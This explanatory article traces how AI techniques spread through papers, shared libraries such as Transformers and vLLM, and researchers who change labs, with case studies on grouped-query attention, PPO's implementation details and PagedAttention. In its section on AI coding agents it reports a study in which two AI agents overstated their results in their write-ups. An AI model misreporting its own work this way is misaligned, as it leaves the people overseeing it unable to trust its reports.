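# How AI techniques spread through open-source libraries and researchers who change labs

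## How does an AI technique travel from one lab to another?

In machine learning, a technique is a reusable method for building, training or running AI models. Diffusion is the spread of a technique from the team that first had it to other teams, and the diffusion lag is the time between the technique's first appearance and its use by a particular other team. Many techniques have already diffused, which is one reason competing companies' models have such similar internal designs. According to *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), an account by the open-source AI company Hugging Face of how it trains its own models, the Chinese Qwen team based its first models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and the makers of Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's.

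A technique can travel in a published paper, in shared code or with a researcher who changes employers. It often travels by several routes at once, so it is hard to tell which one was responsible for its spread.

### Some vocabulary

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model and adjust the weights so that it predicts the text better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in a cheaper stage called post-training, using chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Most leading models are transformers, a design built around attention layers, which combine information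 from different words of a text and give the most relevant words the most influence.

Techniques exist for every stage. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND Corporation study of how labs might protect their methods, sort them into those for pretraining, those for post-training and those for running the finished model. (Their term for techniques is "algorithmic insights", and they leave out weights and raw datasets.)

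### Two examples

An optimizer is a technique for training. After each batch of text, software computes a gradient $g$ for every weight, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight moved a little. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and changes the weight by

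$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ sets the overall step size and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (The full version also corrects both averages during the first steps.) Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ stops weights with large gradients from lurching. Many developers also shrink all weights slightly at every step. A later variant, AdamW, applies that shrinking directly to the weight instead of feeding it through the averages, which comes to a line or two of code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list both among their examples, since the choice of optimizer can decide whether training stays stable.

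Grouped-query attention is a variant of attention whose main benefit comes when the finished model runs. For every word, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the current word's query with the keys of the earlier words and mixes their values according to how well each key matches the query. Many units, called heads, do this in parallel. The software keeps the keys and values of earlier words in a cache, and rereading that cache for each new word is slow. In the classic design, each of the $H$ query heads has its own pair of key and value heads. In multi-query attention, which Noam Shazeer of Google proposed in 2019, all query heads share a single pair. In *GQA*, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) divided the query heads into $G$ groups with one pair per group, so $G=1$ gives multi-query attention and $G=H$ gives the classic design.

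They tested it by converting an existing Google model, T5 XXL, with extra training that used 5% of the original pretraining compute. With eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 seconds to 0.28, while the average score on seven test sets went from 47.2 to 47.1. Multi-query attention was slightly faster, at 0.24 seconds, and scored 46.6. The memory saving can be calculated from an example by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. In Qwen3 8B, 32 query heads share eight pairs, and a text of 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes up 4.5 GiB of cache. The classic design would need four times as much, 18 GiB.

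### The stages of diffusion

A technique that ends up everywhere goes through roughly six stages:

1. Somebody has the idea.
2. A first public description appears, usually a paper.
3. Working code appears. If other people come to treat it as the correct version, it is the reference implementation.
4. A shared library takes the technique in. A library is reusable software that other programs call; for large models the main open-source ones include Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM, Megatron-LM, DeepSpeed and TRL.
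5. A team uses the technique in a large training run.
6. The technique becomes the default, which teams adopt unless they have a reason not to.

Each step has its own lag, and the order can change. Shazeer described multi-query attention in 2019. Ainslie and colleagues note that Google's PaLM used it in 2022 but Meta's LLaMA, released in early 2023, did not. Shazeer was one of PaLM's many authors, but that doesn't show that a lab needed him to adopt the technique. Meta's researchers may have known about it and decided against it because it can make training unstable. When Ainslie and colleagues trained several smaller models with it from scratch, the error spiked repeatedly during pretraining, and the models broke down when further trained on long texts.

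Grouped-query attention spread much faster. The Google paper on it came out in May 2023 and credits Markus Rabe with independently developing the same technique, in code that was already public in Flaxformer, a Google library. By July, Meta's paper on Llama 2 included its own ablation of grouped-query attention (an ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes). Two months is a very short time for a new technique to make it into a pretraining run, so Meta's team may well have settled on the design before the Google paper appeared. If so, we can learn little from the papers' dates about how the idea reached Meta's team, or whether they developed it themselves.

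Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, a running count of designs in an online gallery of language models, shows the last stage. In December 2026, 96 of the gallery's 138 entries used grouped-query attention or a close relative. Multi-head latent attention, a rival that compresses the cache, appeared in 36, and the classic design appeared in four. Models that combine mechanisms can count more than once, and the gallery omits most closed models from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. Raschka thinks grouped-query attention has remained common partly because it is easier to implement and train than multi-head latent attention, even though the latter can give better results for the same amount of cache.

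### The channels

A channel is a route by which a technique spreads. Six of them come up repeatedly.

- Papers carry the idea and the evidence for it. They are usually written after the fact, and Hugging Face complains that they show only what worked, so that every decision looks obvious in hindsight.
- Code carries exact settings and numerical details, such as the value of $\epsilon$ in Adam or the order in which a program adds things up.
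- People carry judgement, the memory of failed attempts, and debugging skill. During the training of its model SmolLM3, Hugging Face had to restart a run after a trillion tokens. An engineer who has lived through that will probably recognise the symptoms sooner the next time, at whatever company.
- Model weights, where a developer releases them, let others run the model and examine its design. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, access to weights can give away some of the techniques behind them. Most of the training procedure stays at home.
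- Model outputs can serve as training data for another model. This is distillation, and it passes on abilities more than methods: the second developer gets a model that can do the thing, without necessarily learning how the first developer got there.
- Informal talk carries anything short enough. Participants in the workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held thought that some of the most valuable techniques, the transformer's attention mechanism included, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

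Learning that a technique works can push other labs to develop it, even if they do not learn how it was done. This is called the demonstration effect. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of nine models similar to OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020, finds that GPT-3 had a strong demonstration effect. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power to build such a model, but they seem to have lacked the conviction that it would be so useful. Among the things that sped up development across the nine cases, the study ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, sponsored computing power second and open-source training tools third. The ranking is a researcher's judgement from a small number of cases, and nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

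### Tacit knowledge and the TEA laser

Tacit knowledge is know-how that its holders have not written down, or cannot write down fully. The best-known study of it, *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in early 1968 but kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970. A journal article followed that June. The device was neither large nor expensive, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

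In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He later visited the North American laboratories where the technique had come from. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had learned from a laboratory with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved. Four of the twelve such transfers Collins mapped involved somebody working elsewhere for a time, for instance on a fellowship or a student placement. The person teaching the technique also needed to have built a laser. Respondents twice described failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

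Even after a visit, attempts regularly failed and led to more visits, because the source laboratories did not know which features mattered. One of them passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which the receiving laboratory could not manage. Another British laboratory had succeeded with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins reckons that a conversation between the British laboratories would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000, but they saw each other as competitors. One scientist described his policy towards visitors as "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

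Collins acknowledges that he chose a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so little of the know-how was yet part of anyone's education, and it was experimental, so skill was visible in the apparatus. He also accepts that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without help.

A later case shows that a visitor can also carry the demonstration effect. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck, and no Western laboratory could get close to their figures. Collins watched a Glasgow team finally manage it in June 1999, with a Moscow physicist at the bench (*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, 2001). The team had visited Moscow the year before and come home convinced that the figures were right, though they hadn't seen any of the disputed measurements made. That trust kept them going through months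 of failure.

Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that people pass on through personal contact. The first is knowledge that people conceal or have no room to print. The second goes missing because the two sides are paying attention to different variables. People can convey the third only by demonstrating it. The fourth is unrecognised, because the expert does something a certain way without realising that it matters, but a visitor can still pick up the habit. The fifth resembles speaking one's native language, which people do without knowing how.

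Code makes the biggest difference to the unrecognised kind of knowledge. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, and the copy failed. A copy of a program is exact, so it includes whatever the programmer did without knowing that it mattered. Collins counts "turnkey" packaging among the ways a difficult experiment becomes routine, and a good library is about as close to that as machine learning gets. But a lab that copies the code does not also get the ability to tell what has gone wrong when the chips are different or the model is ten times larger, and in that respect its position still seems similar to that of the laser builders.

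### Three meanings of "mainly"

Someone who claims that techniques spread mainly through code and people could mean any of three things.

The claim could be that a technique cannot reach another lab without these channels. For the TEA laser, this is nearly true of personal contact.

It could be that they save the most time. If $T$ is the diffusion lag with every channel open and $T_c$ is the lag with channel $c$ closed, then the channel saves $T_c - T$. (An indispensable channel is the extreme case, where $T_c$ is infinite.)

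Or they may carry the most content, meaning the largest share of what the receiving team ends up using. Code has an advantage by this measure. Hugging Face puts the core of Megatron-LM at 93,000 lines, whereas the idea of grouped-query attention fits in a sentence. Yet a one-sentence idea can be what a team is missing, as seems to have been the case for Google and DeepMind in 2020.

Time saved is probably the most useful of the three measures and also the most awkward. If a team could get a technique either from a library or from a new colleague, closing one channel would barely delay it, but closing both may delay it by a year. The time saved by each channel separately therefore doesn't add up to the time saved by both together, and a channel can score close to zero even if it delivered the whole technique. Independent invention also limits how much time a channel can save. Rethink Priorities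 estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on the scaling laws behind it (the regularities that link a model's size, data and computing power to its performance), some other developer would have reached one of those results within about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. By that estimate, the papers saved the quickest rival about six months, however much they contained.

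How quickly a technique travels also depends on the lab receiving it. By Rethink Priorities' dates, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 seven months after OpenAI's paper, while the first successful replication of GPT-3, by Meta, came after 23 months. Both companies could read the same paper. But Meta may have started later, and shortages of computing power and experienced staff held developers back more than missing ideas did, so the 23-month lag reflects Meta's circumstances as much as the channel through which the technique travelled.

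## What does a paper leave out that working code supplies?

Reading about a technique doesn't guarantee being able to make it work. From 2012 to 2017, Raff tried to implement 255 machine-learning papers, the oldest from 1984, without looking at their authors' code. Most of these attempts were for a software library he maintains. He got 162 of the papers (63.5%) to work, as he reports in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019).

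He counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For very large speed-ups, he required only the right order of magnitude, so a method that its authors reported as 700 times faster passed if his version was 300 times faster. He allowed himself standard tools such as PyTorch, a general library for neural networks. He left out papers by friends and colleagues, and any paper whose code he had seen before he reproduced it.

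Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success. The strongest was readability, which he defined as the number of times he had to read the paper before he had a full implementation. This measure is a little circular, since a method that is hard to implement also requires more rereading. He succeeded with every paper that he needed to read only once. He also succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters, the settings that a developer chooses before training starts. His success rate did not differ significantly between papers with and without released code. Raff never used that code, so the result suggests only that authors who share code don't write much clearer papers than authors who don't, not that the code itself is unhelpful.

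He kept no record of why particular attempts failed, but looking back, he blames ambiguous notation, missing steps, equations whose gradients he had to derive himself, and settings that seemed minor but made a big difference. He rarely suspected that the results were false.

Asking the authors seems to have helped a lot. For 50 papers, Raff wrote to the authors, often to get a detail he was missing. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and one of the 24 whose authors did not. By subtraction, he reproduced 139 of the 205 papers whose authors he did not contact (68%).

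At face value, a reply from a paper's authors raised Raff's chances of success from 4% to 85%. The real effect is probably smaller, because authors who answer questions may also be the ones whose methods work, and Raff points out that a reply may have encouraged him to keep trying. These replies are about the closest thing machine learning has to the telephone calls between Collins's laser builders. Unlike the laser builders, Raff usually succeeded from the written source alone. One likely reason is that a reader of a machine-learning paper already has most of the apparatus, since they have the same kind of computer as the author and run the same libraries.

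The 63.5% may be too high for the papers that matter most to frontier labs. Raff was the only person trying, he chose topics that interested him, and some of the methods were so well known that he could consult lecture notes. He never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster (many linked computers), although he had access to one. He did better than average with papers that needed a GPU, the type of chip that most neural networks run on. He suspects that PyTorch and a similar library, TensorFlow, had made GPUs easy to use. If so, shared libraries help people reproduce a paper even when its authors release no code.

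A success rate also hides how long success took. Raff's slowest reproduction took him four and a half years, on and off.

### The 37 details of PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, is a standard algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what went well. Let $r$ be the probability of an action under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Let $A$ be the advantage, which measures how much better the action turned out than expected. PPO adjusts the model to maximise the average of

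$$\min\big(rA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\,1-c,\,1+c)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" means that any $r$ outside the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$ counts as the nearest end of that range. Suppose an action went well, so $A$ is positive. Raising its probability increases the objective until $r$ reaches $1+c$, and after that there is nothing more to gain. This keeps each update small.

A programmer can write the formula in a few lines. But *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide by Shengyi Huang and colleagues, lists 37 further things that OpenAI's code does. Thirteen apply to every task, and the rest to particular ones such as Atari games or simulated robots. For example, the code sets the $\epsilon$ in the Adam optimizer to 0.00001, while PyTorch's default is a thousand times smaller. The PPO paper does not mention this value, and OpenAI's code has no option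 for changing it. The code also gives the layer that picks actions very small initial weights, and it rescales the advantages within each small batch of data instead of across all the data collected. Some of these details probably don't matter. In an experiment the guide cites, the choice between these two ways of rescaling had little effect.

In *Implementation Matters in Deep RL*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO, the older algorithm it replaced. They found that most of PPO's advantage in reward came from "code-level optimizations", which appear only in the code or which the PPO paper describes as side details. So a reader who took only the formula from the PPO paper and wrote the rest from scratch could have missed most of the improvement.

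Copying the official code was not a complete answer either, because OpenAI kept changing it. These are scores that developers reported for PPO on the Atari game Breakout, with training lengths that vary somewhat:

| Code | Breakout score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, original version (July 2017) | 274.8 |
| OpenAI, rewritten version (October 2018) | 114.3 |
| OpenAI, last version (January 2020) | 409.3 |
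| Stable-Baselines3 | 398.0 |
| CleanRL | about 402 |
| RLlib | 201 |

The developers of Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, two independent libraries, closely matched the details of OpenAI's last version, and both libraries get scores close to that version's. A reference implementation is useful for this kind of replication, but somebody first had to work out which version to use as the reference.

The same thing happened with language models. In *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024) examined the code OpenAI had released with its first paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that later became central to ChatGPT. They found important details that people often overlook.

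### Where a library gets its settings

TRL is Hugging Face's library for post-training. Its documentation includes Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, which pairs dozens of papers with settings that users can copy, and comments beside the numbers give their origin. Many of the numbers come from a section of the paper in question. Others do not:

- For GSPO, a variant of PPO from the Qwen team, one setting comes from a comment on GitHub, under a proposed change to another open-source library.
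- For Dr. GRPO, the settings come from the authors' code repository.
- For DeepSeek-V3.2, the paper does not give two of the values that a user needs. Hugging Face borrows one from an earlier DeepSeek paper and suggests a starting point for the other.

The index also has a comment on GRPO, DeepSeek's popular variant of PPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. According to the comment, Hugging Face uses the hyperparameters of DeepSeek-R1, a later model, because the original paper doesn't specify its own. In fact, the original paper gives some of them, including 64 answers per question and a weight of 0.04 on the penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Somebody who copies the example from TRL will train with 16 answers and a weight of 0.001. Both sets of values come from DeepSeek and both presumably worked, but many users will only see the later set,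 so a library can replace a paper's settings as well as fill in missing ones.

A missing value is hard to guess from related papers. In the index, the clipping range $c$ is 10 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.2 to 0.28 for a method called DAPO, and 0.0003 to 0.0004 for GSPO. GSPO's range is so small because the method averages the probability ratio over a whole answer, which leaves the ratio very close to 1. A team that used DAPO's range with GSPO would hardly clip anything, and the program would run without an error message.

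### Techniques that only work at home

If so much depends on the details, a technique may work only in the code where its inventors developed it. Narang, Chung and colleagues tested this at Google in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They rebuilt more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a single codebase, Mesh TensorFlow, and trained each version with the same data and hyperparameters. The unmodified transformer had 223 million weights. They compared the versions on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation.

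Most of the changes did not meaningfully help. The ones that helped fell into three groups. Some were small, such as SwiGLU, which uses a different formula in the layers between the attention layers. It raised the average language-understanding score from 71.7 to 76.0 without adding weights. Others made the model larger or slower. Inventors had developed the rest in Mesh TensorFlow itself.

Narang and colleagues considered more mundane explanations for their results. To check for mistakes in their code, they asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review it. The six who replied all confirmed that it was correct. To check whether the fixed hyperparameters were unfair, they tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best still had a higher error than the plain transformer (2.265 against 2.182). This tested only one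 design, and others might have responded better to tuning. They conclude that techniques often fail to transfer between implementations, and call this a plausible explanation of their results.

Noam Shazeer, William Fedus and Yi Tay helped invent the successful techniques that were developed in the study's own codebase, and all three also co-wrote the study. Shazeer was the first author of the Mesh TensorFlow paper too. The techniques may therefore have done well because the code was familiar or because the people testing them understood them, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

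A technique could become tied to its first codebase in several ways. Its inventors try many versions and keep the one that works with their own optimizer, starting weights and number formats, so these settings become part of the technique without anyone deciding this. This resembles what Collins calls unrecognised knowledge. The technique may also repair a weakness that other codebases don't have. Luck probably plays a part too. If a team tests 30 ideas and publishes the one with the best score, some of that score is luck, which other teams can't reproduce from the code or the paper.

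In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer proposals and larger models. (Their count of 20 modifications includes the unmodified baseline.) Their baseline already included SwiGLU and grouped-query attention, which are now standard. They trained each version with 1.2 billion weights on 23 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over 12 test sets. To estimate how much scores vary by chance, they trained the baseline three times with different random numbers, and its score had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points.

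Six of the 19 changes beat the baseline by more than two standard deviations, six fell short by more than two, and seven were in between. With 19 comparisons, some will look good by chance. After a correction for this, only two gains remained significant. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which rearranges the steps that keep a network's internal numbers in a sensible range, gained 0.7. At 3 billion weights, HybridNorm failed in all three attempts.

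The rest of the results at 3 billion weights are less discouraging than the paper's title suggests. Zhao and colleagues tested seven of the more promising changes at that size, and all seven beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. They ran the larger baseline only once, so an unusually low baseline score could have made all seven look better than they are. But the smallest gap is more than four times the standard deviation they measured at 1.2 billion weights. Several of the changes probably do transfer, and the smaller experiment may have been too noisy to show it.

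One of the failures Zhao and colleagues reported shows how code can affect whether a technique appears to work. HyperConnections replaces the single stream of numbers that runs from layer to layer with several parallel streams, and the full version mixes them on the way into each layer. The shared code that Zhao and colleagues used has nowhere to add that mixing step, so they tested a partial version. It scored two points below the baseline and broke down at 3 billion weights. The inventors had reported good results with the full version in a much larger model, so this test would be a poor reason for a lab to drop HyperConnections, because the result reflects the test code more than the technique.

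### Fewer papers now come with code

For a while, more and more researchers released code. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, the share of papers with open code rose from 27.6% in 2016 to over 60% from 2019 onwards, the year the organisers introduced a reproducibility checklist (Zhou, Brunke and colleagues, 2023, *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*).

Code sharing has recently started to fall. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, looked at accepted papers from five top conferences in machine learning and computer vision between 2021 and 2025. The share with public code fell at all five in 2025, and at CVPR and ICLR the decline goes back to 2023. They did not measure the causes, but from experience they mention authors who have no time to tidy up their code, developers who have left, and companies that want to slow down competitors. They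 criticize the last reason, arguing that secrecy gains a company only a little time if the paper is complete, and that an incomplete paper has little scientific value. A little time may be all the company wants, however.

Released code has gaps too. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe code that does something different from its paper, or that lacks a processing step behind the published results. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code for a group of language-model benchmarks, and only 39% of the repositories worked without changes.

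Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with official code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without any, but they note that this is only a correlation. Authors may release code mainly when they expect a paper to do well. Well-known groups may also attract more citations whether or not they release code. Chu and colleagues found that citations correlated with the prominence of a benchmark's authors as well as with code that ran at the first attempt. A theoretical paper may have both no code to release and a smaller audience. Raff (2022), in *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, reanalysed his old collection of papers with a more careful statistical model and again found more citations for papers with code. However, he had chosen those papers out of personal interest, and his model could not rule out hidden causes either. To settle the question,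 someone would have to decide at random which authors release their code. Even a causal effect on citations would not show that more labs had adopted the techniques, because citations measure attention.

Many researchers acknowledge in their code repositories the earlier repositories they built on. In the same study, Hicsonmez and colleagues found that a fifth of the acknowledged repositories received 81.5% of the acknowledgements, so reuse is very concentrated. The most popular included many large general-purpose models whose developers share the weights but not always the training code or data. When a technique gets into a popular repository, everyone who builds on that repository gets the technique too, whether or not they have read the paper, while most released code probably finds few users.

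### Can AI agents write the missing code?

An AI coding agent is a language model that writes programs, runs them and uses the results to correct them. If an agent can build a working version from the paper, it matters less whether the authors released their code.

In 2025 agents could only partly do this. On OpenAI's PaperBench, which tests whether agents can replicate 20 conference papers from scratch, the best agent in the original tests earned 21% of the available marks. Paper2Code, a system in which several agents divide up the work, later reached roughly 45% on a public benchmark, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. These scores include credit for partial replications, so they aren't comparable to Raff's 63.5%, which is a share of papers.

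Those figures are now badly out of date. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reported that by May 2026, most people its writer met at frontier labs wrote code entirely through AI systems. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimization tasks. The engineering half of replication, turning a clear description into a working program, is probably no longer a serious obstacle.

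Some recent tests come close to requiring an agent to rebuild a known tool without its code. One task in Vals AI's *RSI Index* gives agents 24 hours and a single GPU, without internet access, to compress a body of data as tightly as they can. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, reached 1.2505 bits per byte at a cost of $443. That is within 0.6% of the 1.2435 achieved by the reference program, a specialised compressor called NNCP.

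The agent may have learned about such compressors in training, so it may not have worked everything out alone. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also kept its agents off the internet in a recent research test. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning ingredients all resembled published ones. This suggests that agents have also become a way for techniques to spread. A team can get a technique from a model trained on thousands of papers and repositories without having read any of them.

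Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how well agents do without a paper to work from. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent technique that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes and that their main test models could not have known. The agents had to find their own method that improved a model as much. After experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

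This was a test of invention, so it does not show that agents struggle to turn papers into code. If anything, it shows how much a paper can still help them, because without it they missed at least 85% of the gain. However, the test covered only one technique, and a larger budget might have helped. Two newer models already knew of the technique from their training and did better, but they may simply have been more capable, so the improvement can't all be attributed to that knowledge. They still didn't fully match the inventors' results, so knowing of the technique was evidently not enough to make it work as well.

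An agent also can't look up a setting that nobody published. It has to find the value by experiment, and larger models require more computation per experiment. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, a run with 1.2 billion weights took about 16 hours on one machine with eight chips, and a run with 3 billion took about three days on two. HybridNorm worked at the smaller size but broke down at the larger one, so testing only the smaller model would have given the wrong answer. A frontier lab's training runs are far larger than either. At that size, settings that have already worked in a large run are very valuable, and an agent can't spare a lab much of the computation needed to find them again.

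## How do Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM spread new model designs?

A lab that releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has to make sure that working code exists for it. Nobody can run the model without a program that puts each weight in the right place. Hugging Face Transformers includes such programs for hundreds of designs. vLLM, a separate library, runs many of the same models fast enough to serve large numbers of users. Neither library contains the recipe the lab used to train the model.

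Transformers began as a PyTorch version of BERT, a model for understanding text that Google published in October 2018 with TensorFlow code. Hugging Face, then a small start-up that made a chatbot, released the PyTorch version that November. The company later added models from other labs and, in 2019, gave the package its present name.

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025), which announced the current major version, reports that the library grew from 40 model designs to over 400 in five years. It also reports that more than 750,000 sets of uploaded weights worked with the library and that daily installs had risen from 20,000 to over 3 million. Installs overstate the number of users because automated systems often reinstall the same software for every test. In 2026 Hugging Face moved to weekly releases, so users get a newly added design within days without installing an unfinished version.

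### From one lab's model to everyone's tools

A new design usually takes this path:

1. A developer, from the lab or from Hugging Face, writes the design as a set of classes. A class is a template from which a program builds a working part, here the attention block, the feed-forward block that follows it, and the decoder layer that combines the two.
2. If the design resembles an existing one, the developer writes only the differences, in what Hugging Face calls a modular file. A tool expands this into a complete file that people can read on its own.
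3. The lab uploads the weights to Hugging Face's website, with a small configuration file that names the class and gives the sizes of its parts.
4. A user's program reads the configuration, builds the model from the class and loads the weights.
5. Other tools use the same definition. Unsloth, Axolotl and TRL use it to train the model further, and serving engines such as vLLM can use it to run the model before anyone has written a faster version for them.

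Someone who already has one of these tools can then use the new design after an upgrade, usually without changing their own code.

The differences in step 2 can be tiny. To compute a query, Llama multiplies the current word's list of numbers $x$ by a learned matrix, so $q = W_q x$. Qwen3 computes

$$q = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(W_q x)$$

where RMSNorm rescales the numbers to a standard size, and it does the same to the keys. This technique is called QK-norm. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared the two attention classes in Transformers and found two added lines and two changed ones, plus an optional switch that is off by default. The Qwen team credits the idea to a 2023 paper by Dehghani and colleagues at Google, and uses it to keep training stable. So a paper is the acknowledged source of the idea, and the library then made it available to everybody who uses Qwen3.

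New techniques can also spread from one piece of shared code into many existing models. Hugging Face keeps a plain version of attention in each model's file but has moved the faster versions, such as FlashAttention, into a common interface. FlashAttention gives the same result as ordinary attention but moves much less data in and out of the GPU's slower memory. When someone adds a faster version to the interface, models that use the interface can benefit without being rewritten individually.

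The code in Transformers is usually a reimplementation, because labs tend to train their large models with other software, such as Megatron-LM or their own. Other developers still treat the Transformers version as the reference. In the version 5 announcement, Georgi Gerganov, who created llama.cpp, an engine for running models on personal computers, describes Transformers as the place to go for reference implementations. An engineer on SGLang, another serving engine, expects to spend less time rewriting models and more on making them fast. Both are partners praising a product at its launch, but their tools do work closely with it.

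### How vLLM fits more users on a chip

vLLM is a serving engine, which is software that runs a finished model for many users at once. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their collaborators released the code in June 2023. The paper, *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* by Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023), followed in September, so in this case the code was public about three months before the full written account.

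A GPU spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. Each read can serve many requests, so an engine is more efficient when it handles more of them together. The key-value cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier words, often limits how many requests the engine can handle at once. Grouped-query attention makes this cache smaller, but every request still needs its own, and it grows with each word.

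Kwon and colleagues give the example of OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights. For each token, each of its 40 layers stores a key and a value of 5,120 numbers, at two bytes per number:

$$2 \times 5{,}120 \times 40 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 819{,}200\ \text{bytes} \approx 800\ \text{KB}$$

The model can handle 2,048 tokens, so the cache for one request can take up about 1.6 GB. On a GPU with 40 GB of memory, the weights occupy 26 GB and roughly 12 GB remain for the cache, enough for about 15,700 tokens.

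The length of an answer isn't known in advance, so earlier engines reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each request, often long enough for the longest possible answer. At 2,048 tokens per request, only seven requests fit into the 12 GB. If each uses only 300 tokens, 85% of the reserved space stays empty. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues measured, only 20% to 38% of the cache memory held actual tokens.

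PagedAttention borrows its solution from operating systems, which have long divided a computer's memory into small pages. vLLM divides the cache into blocks that each hold, say, 16 tokens, and keeps a block table for every request. The first row of the table gives the location of tokens 1 to 16, the second that of tokens 17 to 32, and so on, so the blocks can be anywhere in memory. Each row also records how many places in its block are full. When the model produces a new token, vLLM stores its key and value in the last block if there is room. Otherwise, it takes any free block and adds a row to the table. The attention code uses the table to find the earlier keys and values. When the request ends, its blocks become free again.

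With this method, a request of 300 tokens takes 19 blocks and wastes four places. By the same arithmetic as before, 51 such requests fit on the GPU instead of seven. Real gains were smaller because requests vary in length and memory is not the only limit. Kwon and colleagues measured two to four times the throughput of the best existing systems at the same delay. Several answers to the same question can also share the blocks that hold the question. However, table lookups made the attention step 20% to 26% slower than in a highly optimised competing system.

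PagedAttention changes how an engine stores the cache, not what the model calculates, so it works with models that are already trained. Anyone who has served a model with vLLM since 2023 has used it. Other software has adopted it too, and Hugging Face added a version to Transformers with the fifth release. A new kind of attention or a new optimizer cannot spread this way. A library upgrade lets people run models built with it, but another lab normally has to use it in its next training run to benefit.

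### Support from the first day

Day-0 support means that a library can run a new model on the day it is released. The lab typically shares the design with the library's developers in confidence, and together they write and test the code before the weights are public. This helps the lab because most people who try a new model do so in its first days, and a slow or faulty implementation makes the model look bad.

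In July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by former OpenAI staff, released its first large open-weight model, Inkling. The vLLM team (2026) listed three new components in it: an attention variant based on the relative positions of words, a short convolution (a small filter that mixes neighbouring words) and "shared expert sinks". The sinks are a change to the mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token uses only a few of many parallel sub-networks. As Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* reports, Inkling worked on the first day in Transformers, vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, so the three unfamiliar components entered four widely used code bases at once. SGLang's developers had also worked with the company, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Inkling, a Frontier Multimodal Model* (2026).

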